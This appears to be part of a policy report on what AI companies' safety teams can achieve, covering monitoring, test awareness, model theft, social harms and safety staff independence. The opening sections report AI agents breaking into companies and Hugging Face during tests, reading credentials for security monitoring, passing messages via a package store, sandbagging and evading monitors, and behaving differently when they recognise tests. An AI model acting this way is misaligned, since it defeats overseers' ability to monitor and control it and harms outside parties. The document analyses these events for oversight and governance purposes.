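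A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to do difficult work, which gives the monitors something like those notes. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher had done.

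In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies during misconfigured tests. The models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had deliberately weakened the protections in their incidents. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to compromise the company's infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, as saying that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

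A model escaping during a test of dangerous capabilities is one of the dangers a safety team is best placed to reduce, because the company owns the model, the test and the computers. Such tests require the company to turn off some safeguards, but not the monitoring that would alert staff to an escape. METR has called on companies to log these incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

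### Models that recognise tests

Test results are misleading if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that when GPT-6 Astra was set to reason at length, it showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, Forkast reported. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

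A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. To check whether recognising tests affected Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model may be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in real life than its tests would suggest. The difference could be larger in a model that recognises tests in ways Anthropic can't find and suppress.

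When researchers told OpenAI's Astra model to evade monitoring, it could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during simulated sabotage, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Because the model was following instructions, these results don't show whether it tends to do this on its own. In OpenAI's wider tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

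OpenAI called the decline in its ability to monitor Astra serious, Axios reported, but said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Monitors that looked only at Astra's actions, not its reasoning, worked better than they had with Sol, but they may not detect a plan until the model has begun to carry it out. METR's fairly hopeful view of monitoring in May depended on models reasoning in readable language, and by September OpenAI's flagship had moved away from that.

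### Rivals and open-weight models

A safety team can't test a rival's unreleased model, read its logs or close its customers' accounts. It can publish research and set an example, but the rival decides whether to act on either. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged this limit to its work against misuse, describing AI as only one part of a wider ecosystem and itself as only one part of that.

Open-weight models shorten the time a safeguard stays useful. If Mozilla is right that the best of them are a little over four months behind the leading closed models, someone who can't use a new closed model for hacking may be able to download something similar about four months later. That estimate is for general ability, so the gap in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

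A four-month delay can still be very useful. If defenders get early access to a model that finds flaws in software, they can repair many of those flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. The delay helps much less against a new biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine would usually take longer. A safety team that delays misuse should therefore ask what anyone will do with the extra time.

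A company that releases its own open-weight model has to do nearly all of its safety work before the release. Its safety team may understand the model better than anyone else, but afterward it can do little more than publish a warning.

### Stolen models

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the same effect as an open-weight release, except that the company doesn't choose when it happens and may not know about it. The thief can run the model without the company's monitors or account bans. Training the model to refuse more reliably won't help much either, since the thief can train the refusals away.

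The July incident also gives some reason to worry about model theft. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI didn't report that anyone had stolen a model. But if its agents could get that far while trying to pass a test, a foreign intelligence service with similar tools might get as far on purpose. OpenAI later moved the research models involved into restricted storage.

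Protecting model weights is mainly a job for computer security staff. A safety team can help by telling them which models would be most dangerous if stolen and by asking researchers to keep fewer copies. It can also look for illicit distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another one on its answers. This doesn't require a break-in, but the copier has to send the model large numbers of questions, so the company has a chance to notice. Closing the copier's accounts stops them from collecting more answers through those accounts, but doesn't recover the answers they already have.

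### Misuse by the company's own leaders

The people in charge of an AI company could use its models to gain power for themselves. They might order staff to train a model that secretly favours their interests, or use an unreleased model to spy on critics and break into rivals' systems. They wouldn't need to get past the safeguards that apply to customers, because companies often run internal models without those safeguards.

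A safety team is badly placed to prevent a company's own leaders from misusing its AI. The team may have the logs that would reveal the misuse, but the leaders can restrict access to those logs, call the project confidential or fire the person who asks about it. Staff who discover a rogue model report it to the company's leaders and expect help, but if the leaders are responsible for the problem, the report goes to the people with the most reason to hide it.

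A company could make secret misuse by its leaders harder by adopting precautions before anyone needs them. It could require several people to approve changes to a model's training, keep records that no executive can delete, and train the model to refuse illegal orders even from the company. Each precaution would increase the number of people who had to cooperate. But leaders with enough control could eventually remove all of them, so someone outside the company also needs the power to inspect it and intervene. Public evidence about this kind of misuse is thin, and probably would be whether or not any leader had tried it.

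### An illustrative calculation

In a simple model, the share of the total risk that a safety team removes is s × d × a × (1 − u). Here s is the share of the risk that passes through the company, d is the chance that the team detects it, a is the chance that the company acts on the finding, and u is the share of the prevented harm that happens anyway through substitutes, such as another company's AI model.

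As an invented example, suppose the world faces 100 units of harm from some kind of misuse, and half of it passes through one company's model (s = 0.5). The team detects 60% of those 50 units (d = 0.6), which is 30. The company acts on 70% of what the team detects (a = 0.7), which is 21. But 40% of the harm it stops then happens through a substitute (u = 0.4), so the team prevents 12.6 units, or about 13% of the total, despite doing fairly well at every step. Perfect detection would raise this to 21%. Even if the company also acted on every detection and there were no substitutes, the team could prevent only 50%, because the other half of the harm doesn't pass through the company's model.

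The weakest term differs between dangers. The values below are also invented, but they roughly follow the evidence on each danger. In the rows about a company's own models, s is 1 because the total includes only the risk from that company.

| Danger | s | d | a | u | Risk removed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and propaganda by customers | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5% | Substitutes |
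| Hacking that needs a leading model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 40% | Detection |
| Misbehaviour in the company's own tests | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 32% | Acting on alerts |
| Rivals' and others' open-weight models | 0 | – | – | – | 0% | Reach |
| Theft of the company's model | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12% | Detection |
| Misuse by the company's leaders | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 4% | Acting on findings |

The formula overstates the team's effectiveness because it assumes that all harm is equally easy to detect and that acting on a finding stops the harm completely. In practice, the most skilled attackers probably do more damage and are harder to catch, so a team that finds 70% of abusers may prevent much less than 70% of the harm. And if the company closes an account after three weeks of attacks, the harm from those weeks has already happened.

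Other omissions make the team look less effective than it is, because the formula leaves out the benefits of delaying harm, deterring people from trying, and publishing research that makes rivals' models safer. The terms can also change together. As open-weight models catch up, u rises for hacking, and the 40% in the table could fall quickly. If models get better at recognising tests and hiding their reasoning, d falls for misbehaviour inside the company. If d were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the team would remove only 16% of that risk.

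A company can't do much about s. It could raise its share by attracting more customers, including criminals who now use other models, but that would hardly make the world safer. It has much more control over a. In the row on misbehaviour during tests, raising a from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the risk removed, to 64%. A company could get much of that improvement without new science by giving the people who receive an alert the authority to stop an expensive experiment and making sure they don't suffer for using it.

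## Whether the remit should include social and economic harms

Social and economic harms are damage to users or society that falls short of catastrophe, such as discrimination, manipulation, a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, or a translator's loss of work to one. A safety team could stop every hacker and contain every rogue model without addressing these harms. AI companies employ people to study them, but the companies' safety frameworks mostly leave them out. People who agree that safety teams should exist disagree about whether this division of labour is sensible.

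### Three views of the remit

Some people want safety teams to work only on catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe may be impossible to reverse and few people are trying to prevent one. The philosopher Toby Ord made the general argument in *The Precipice* (2020). If a disaster wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and future generations would never get to live. He estimated that the world spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies don't destroy humanity. Those who want the narrower remit argue that the few people who understand advanced AI should work on dangers nobody else will handle, since courts, regulators and journalists already look into discrimination and fraud. Hardly any of them conclude that companies should ignore lesser harms.

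Others want a broad remit because present harms are certain and have identifiable victims. In 2023, Timnit Gebru and three of her co-authors on the paper behind her dispute with Google argued that companies were already harming people with AI, and that talk of future superintelligence was a distraction. Teams working on present harms also get much more feedback than teams trying to prevent extinction. They can find out, for example, whether changing how a chatbot talks to people in distress helped. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that if AI safety comes to mean preventing extinction, people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may resist safety measures of every kind.

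Large AI companies mostly have separate teams for different harms. Anthropic, for example, has a societal impacts team and a group of economists as well as people who test for dangerous capabilities. Separating the work makes sense because few people can judge both a virus experiment and a survey on loneliness, and because constant user complaints could otherwise take up all the time meant for rarer dangers.

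But one team may end up with influence over releases while another only publishes papers. Some problems also belong to more than one team. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o put vulnerable users at risk, and it came from training the model to win approval, which alignment researchers also worry about in more powerful systems.

### What safety researchers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI safety research focuses on extinction as much as people assume. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from influential work, and kept 383 after screening and reading them.

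Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning models that fail when their data is messy or unusual. The smallest, about undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed extinction. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering for aircraft and medicines, and that the field should welcome people with many motives.

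The search method partly explains this result. "Robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning, so it would bring in many papers about noisy data. A model misreading a blurry photograph is very different from the harms Gebru had in mind, and the researchers didn't search for words such as "fairness" or "unemployment". They also concentrated on peer-reviewed work and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review is good evidence that AI safety isn't only about extinction, but it provides little evidence that safety researchers already study social harms.

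For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an AI model, they classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Company researchers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most work on ethics and bias to universities.

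The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where AI in everyday use could do serious damage, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. After dividing credit for jointly written papers, the researchers counted eight company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. They counted six company papers on behavioural topics such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots.

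The 4% figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because it is a share of all generative AI papers, including those about making models faster or more capable. Strauss and colleagues classed about 16% of company papers, roughly 245, as safety research. If company papers followed the same pattern as the whole sample, about 30 of those 245 (around 13%) covered one of the eight areas. Many of these would be about factual errors, which companies have a commercial reason to fix.

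A keyword search can also miss relevant work. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on whether heavy use of ChatGPT is associated with loneliness and dependence. Its title uses the terms "affective use" and "emotional well-being", which weren't among the search terms. The search also left out words about job losses, so its figures don't measure how much companies study them.

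Even so, the gap is probably real. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. A finding that a product is addictive could hurt sales or turn up in a lawsuit, and people who entered the field to prevent extinction may be less interested in loneliness. Effects on people may also be harder to study. A researcher can test a model alone in an afternoon, but to study its effect on people she needs access to private conversations, consent and several months. Whatever the cause, these figures weaken the argument that catastrophic risk is the neglected subject. It may be neglected in the world as a whole, but AI companies seem to neglect effects on users more.

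### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. Under those rules, the company could not release a model that still rated High on persuasion even with safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

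OpenAI gave several reasons for not treating persuasion as a tracked risk. It already banned people from using its products to manipulate political views, and its investigators looked for influence operations. It thought many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for recording where an image or video came from. It also said persuasion didn't meet its criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed.

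Propaganda most likely failed OpenAI's requirements that a harm be measurable and that it be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It usually works over months, alongside news, advertising and family arguments, so one model's contribution is very hard to measure. Governments and political parties also used propaganda long before chatbots, so OpenAI may not have counted the danger as new.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he was "definitely not okay" with the change, because including persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version and other companies' frameworks lacked it. OpenAI didn't even put persuasion among its Research Categories, a lower tier for dangers, such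 as nuclear weapons, that may deserve tracking later.

OpenAI is right that it can't protect a country from propaganda by itself, which is a reason not to hold it responsible for the whole problem. But that isn't a reason to drop persuasion from its framework, since OpenAI still tracks cyberattacks, which it can't protect a country from by itself either.

### Psychological harm to users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people were in more than one group. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so The Decoder calculated that each of the first two groups included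 about 1.2 million people and the third about 560,000.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people like them. Some may have found it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a relative.

The figures are also uncertain because such rare cases are hard to count. If 150 out of every 100,000 users are in danger, an automated detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 135 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. Simply counting the flags would then overstate the true number by more than half. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change considerably as its methods improved.

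Several families believe ChatGPT caused harm. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California courts that month, four of them over suicides.

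The Raines said in their complaint that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nobody stepped in. If that is true, OpenAI detected the danger but didn't act on it effectively, which is much the same problem it had in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI made changes quickly after the Raines sued. It acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the 120-day programme of improvements that the company announced a week later. OpenAI planned to send some conversations with people in acute distress to models that reason for longer, strengthen protections for teenagers and let users name a trusted contact. It added parental controls at the end of September. In February 2026, it removed the GPT-4o model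 from ChatGPT. Some users had grown deeply attached to the model, and plaintiffs in several of the lawsuits blamed it.

More than 170 mental health clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies by writing good answers, rating existing ones or advising on method. OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company also tested the model on conversations it chose for their difficulty.

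| Type of difficult conversation | Replies that met OpenAI's guidelines, earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These are large improvements in a few months, and they suggest that a safety team can do a lot about this kind of harm when the company makes it a priority. They also show how badly the August 2025 version, which people were already using, handled some of these conversations. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines and ran the tests itself. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71–77% of the time, so there isn't always a clear right answer. Most importantly, the tests assessed only the model's replies and did not track whether people who read them felt better or stayed alive.

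Anthropic's societal impacts team has studied the same problem using its own data. It reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship. In January 2026, researchers who studied 1.5 million conversations reported that severe cases, such as Claude encouraging a user's false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more highly, so training on their ratings could make the problem worse, as with the GPT-4o update.

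Psychological harm might be large enough to count as catastrophic. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, which in a population of 800 million is about 72,000 people. If a chatbot raised that number by just 3%, it would cause more than 2,000 deaths a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A 3% reduction would save as many lives. ChatGPT's users aren't a typical sample of humanity, and nobody knows whether the effect is good, bad or close to zero. But if it were bad, the deaths would happen one at a time in dozens of countries, and no one would call it a catastrophe. Size is therefore a poor reason to leave psychological harm out of a safety team's remit.

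OpenAI has partly accepted this. In October 2025, six months after it stopped tracking persuasion, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on new models. Its staff can cite the results in internal arguments, but the company didn't announce a score that would prevent a release.

### Job losses

A model that does exactly what its customer wants can still put somebody out of work. Job losses differ from most of the problems a safety team deals with because the harm comes from the product working well, so better training won't remove it.

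Companies can measure the change, though, and Anthropic has published more of these measurements than most. In February 2025, it launched the Economic Index, which uses its Clio tool to match conversations with occupational tasks. The first report found that people in about 36% of occupations seemed to be using AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, but in only about 4% for at least three-quarters. People worked with Claude in 57% of cases, for example to learn something or improve a draft, and handed the task over in the other 43%.

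Strauss and colleagues complained that Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that built Claude into their software. Anthropic included those businesses in its September 2025 report, and the results changed. The businesses handed Claude the whole task in 77% of cases. Businesses are more likely than individuals to reorganise a department around a tool, so leaving them out could have made AI's effect on jobs look milder than it was.

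These reports record what people ask Claude to do, but they don't measure how that affects people's jobs. An accountant who uses Claude for half her tasks might lose her job, take on more clients or throw away most of the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists compared their data with American employment figures. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative evidence that employers had become slower to hire young people in those occupations.

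Anthropic could do little about job losses from AI if the evidence for them became stronger. It could refuse to sell Claude to employers who planned layoffs, but it would have to find out their plans, and they could buy from someone else. It could build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but customers decide how to use those tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and the company went on selling it, which looks hypocritical. The warning was still more useful to governments than silence would have been, because they need time to prepare measures such as retraining, tax changes and benefits.

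A company's economists can warn of economic harms only if they are free to publish their findings. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on AI's negative economic effects. Its four sources said the company preferred to publish favourable findings, and at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was putting AI into the world.

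OpenAI rejected the charge. A spokesperson said its economists did rigorous work and examined where AI might cause disruption as well as where it brought benefits. The company had hired its first chief economist the year before and had since expanded the team's work. It had also published unwelcome findings. In 2023, its researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers.

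Neither account settles the matter. Economists often disagree about whether a paper is ready, and people who leave a company may remember the disagreement differently from those who stay. The simplest test would be a list of the studies OpenAI began and what became of each, but it hasn't published one. Kwon's argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI can't solve unemployment by itself, and publishing the evidence may be the most helpful thing it can do.

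### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known example of a company accused of measuring a social harm and concealing the result. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

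The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on most of the other problems in the survey, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This objection is reasonable. The researchers had asked teenagers what they thought the app did to them, and people are often wrong about what makes them unhappy.

Another study was harder to dismiss. According to court documents made public in November 2025, Meta's researchers found in 2020 that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and didn't publish the findings. The company said the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would say they felt better without it. That could well be true, since participants in such an experiment know whether they have given up Facebook. But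 Meta could have published the result with that warning and let other researchers try to improve on the method.

A group of states sued Meta in 2023, and the trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that Meta designed its apps to encourage compulsive use by children and misled the public about the danger, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta designed its software to increase use even if this damaged users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*. Eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to settle for up to $17 billion over ten years. It still denies the allegations, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Because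 the case was settled, no court has decided whether Meta hid what it knew.

Meta (2026) gave a total of about $18 billion, including a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas. That total is not certain, because about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, although Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she had concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential.

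Under the settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across both apps and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction. It must also hide the number of likes on posts and offer teenagers a feed that its algorithms haven't personalised. If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit falls to one hour for each app. Meta argues that teenagers who can't use one app move to another. It also has an obvious interest in restricting its competitors, but teenagers switching apps is a real problem, and the settlement is an attempt to deal with it.

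Critics doubt that such changes are enough. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2026), Katharina Kopp points out that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so holding young people's attention is "the business model working as intended". A safety team can recommend removing a harmful filter, but it is unlikely to persuade executives to seek less of their users' time. AI companies have mostly sold subscriptions and access to their models, which gives them less reason to prolong conversations. That may change, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

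The case could also discourage companies from researching the harm they cause. Internal research gave the states much of their evidence, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, and a cautious lawyer might advise an AI company not to study the subject at all. Fewer companies will look for harm if those that do pay more than those that don't. Strauss and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some legal liability when they share data with outside researchers. This would help, but the protection should cover only the act of sharing, so that a company can't escape liability for harm by disclosing it.

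### Measuring, disclosing, mitigating and compensating

People who argue about whether social harms belong in the remit often don't say what they want the safety team to do about them. A company might have a duty to measure a harm, disclose what it finds, mitigate the harm or compensate the people who suffered it. Someone can reasonably think Anthropic should measure job losses without thinking it should prevent them.

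Measuring social and economic harms is the duty a safety team can perform best. Only the company has all the conversations, and its staff can compare users before and after a change to the model. The team needs social scientists and clinicians as well as engineers, and permission to contact users who agree to take part. It should also decide in advance what it will measure, because a team that chooses afterwards can pick whatever improved. The company cannot measure effects on jobs by itself, because its data has to be combined with employment records that governments hold.

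Disclosure is harder for a safety team to guarantee. Its researchers can write an honest report, but executives and lawyers usually decide whether anyone outside sees it. The disputes at Google, Meta and OpenAI were all about that decision, and in each case the company had a respectable reason for holding work back, such as a weak method or a missed deadline. A company could publicly promise to publish certain measurements on fixed dates, whatever the results. An executive who wanted to hide a bad result would then have to break that promise instead of asking for another round of revisions. Meta's settlement goes further by creating an independent research foundation, with data from users who consent, and an auditor who can take concerns directly to the states.

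How far a safety team can mitigate a harm depends on the harm's source. Psychological harm comes partly from what the model writes, so staff can retrain the model, test it in long conversations and arrange for someone to respond when a user seems to be in danger. Product teams have to share this work because they control reminders, age checks and the design of the app. Safety staff should be able to hold back a release over psychological harm, as they can over a cyber risk. OpenAI could require its Safety Advisory Group to approve the release of any model that scores below a set minimum on the company's mental health tests. Clinicians would have to help choose that minimum, and it would sometimes be wrong, but the company already accepts imperfect thresholds for biology.

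The safety team can do very little about job losses, and making it responsible for them would be a mistake. The team would fail, and executives might then take its other advice less seriously. Economists in a separate group, with its own right to publish, can measure the losses. Catastrophic risks also need people who work on nothing else, since a distressed user will always seem more urgent than a danger that may never arrive. Separate teams are therefore best, provided that the people who study how models affect users have some power over releases and meet regularly with those who study catastrophic risks. They need to meet because a model that is very good at keeping a lonely person talking may also be good at manipulating the staff who supervise it.

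The company and the courts should decide compensation. Safety staff shouldn't, because they would then have a reason to find less harm. In Los Angeles, a teenage girl won damages of $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google for negligent design that contributed to her mental health problems, and Meta is appealing. A court can examine which product she used and what it did, but a translator who lost her clients to AI usually couldn't say which company's model had replaced her. Public benefits, perhaps funded by taxing the companies, would suit her better than a lawsuit. Where an injured user does sue, the safety team's records may be the best evidence available, so the lawyers who defend the company shouldn't choose which records to keep.

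## How much independence safety staff have inside the company

A safety team can find a real danger and propose a good remedy, yet change nothing because the executives who control its budget, publications and jobs don't want to hear about the problem. Companies often call their safety staff independent, but the word is too vague to check. An outsider could verify the answers to the questions below if the company cooperated.

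| Question | Sign of independence | Evidence an outsider could request |
|---|---|---|
| To whom does the team report? | A manager who isn't responsible for launches | The organisation chart |
| Who can overrule it? | A named executive, who has to give written reasons | A yearly count of rejected recommendations |
| Who sets its budget and computing power? | The board, at least a year ahead | The amount promised and the amount used |
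| Can it reach the board directly? | Regular meetings without executives in the room | The dates of those meetings |
| May it publish? | Yes, after a fixed period, apart from listed secrets | A list of studies begun and studies published |
| Who can dismiss its staff? | No executive acting alone | The written rule, and how often the company used it |

Safety staff's independence probably depends most on who can fire them. A researcher may have the right to publish and know a director personally, but she is unlikely to use either advantage if her manager can fire her for doing so.

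Complete independence would be a mistake, though. If nobody could overrule the safety team, its members would make the release decisions, and voters didn't choose them either. It is enough that an executive who overrules the team has to do so in writing, where the board will see it.

### Internal audit

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management among three groups, known as the "three lines of defence". The people who run the business manage its risks from day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing what they claim, and report to the board rather than to the chief executive.

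Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed this model for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Most safety teams would belong with the risk specialists. A team that helped design a safeguard can't judge it impartially for the board, so the board also needs auditors.

An auditor at OpenAI in early July 2026 could have found the alert of 27 June, and the advice to let the test continue, by asking for a list of recent security alerts and who had decided what to do about each. She wouldn't have needed to understand how agents were using a package store as a message board. But audits usually take months, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after that alert.

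In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett added that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on how well they recognise bad practice. That last problem is serious in AI because few people outside the safety teams know what good practice looks like.

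The record in banking is discouraging too. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with powerful, well-paid risk officers did better in the crisis. An AI company whose auditors lacked status would probably gain little from them except extra paperwork.

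### Lessons from independent agencies

Governments have also had to protect people whose job is to resist their leaders. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recommends that labs copy bodies such as the US Federal Reserve. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve could overheat the economy before every election. To make this harder, its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president needs a good reason to remove them, and the bank pays its costs from interest on government securities rather than from money granted by Congress.

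Caputo compared these protections with OpenAI's as they stood in 2024. The chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's framework gave members no protection against removal. If the Preparedness team reported a danger and the group thought it wasn't a real problem, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it got its information from groups whose membership he controlled.

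He proposes modest remedies. The board would have to ratify appointments to these groups, members would be protected from removal, and the company would fund their work from a reserve that didn't depend on its growth. At an AI company, the reserve would also have to include computing power, because Superalignment was promised a generous amount and still struggled to get chips.

Caputo concedes that this would add friction and take resources away from pursuing AI's benefits. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies resist the president. But part of the case against independent agencies is that voters chose the president and not the officials who resist him, which doesn't apply to OpenAI's chief executive because no voter chose him. The analogy is weaker in another way, because Congress can stop a president from abolishing the Federal Reserve, whereas a company can usually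 rewrite its own rules. The protections Caputo wants depend on a board that would stand up to the chief executive, which OpenAI's board did unsuccessfully in November 2023.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Jan Leike resigned. The first members included Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) pointed out that he would therefore be helping to oversee himself. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

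The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained stronger commitments in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its new corporate structure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety. The committee would belong to the non-profit foundation, not the for-profit company. It could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model met the company's own conditions for release. Its chair could attend the for-profit company's board meetings but would not be a member of that board.

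On paper, this is a strong check on management, because a committee of a non-profit can stop the company from selling a product, and two states have that commitment in writing. But the power in the agreement concerns releases, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. There is no publicly known case of the committee using the power against management's wishes. OpenAI's leaders also brief the committee on safety evaluations, so it has Caputo's problem of depending on the people it oversees for information.

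Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, a little over a year after he announced the concessions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. It also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

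These are allegations, and OpenAI may disprove them. If Bonta is right, either the committee didn't know the company was breaking the policies, or it knew and failed to stop it. An outsider would need the committee's minutes to tell which.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has put much of its formal protection in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise.

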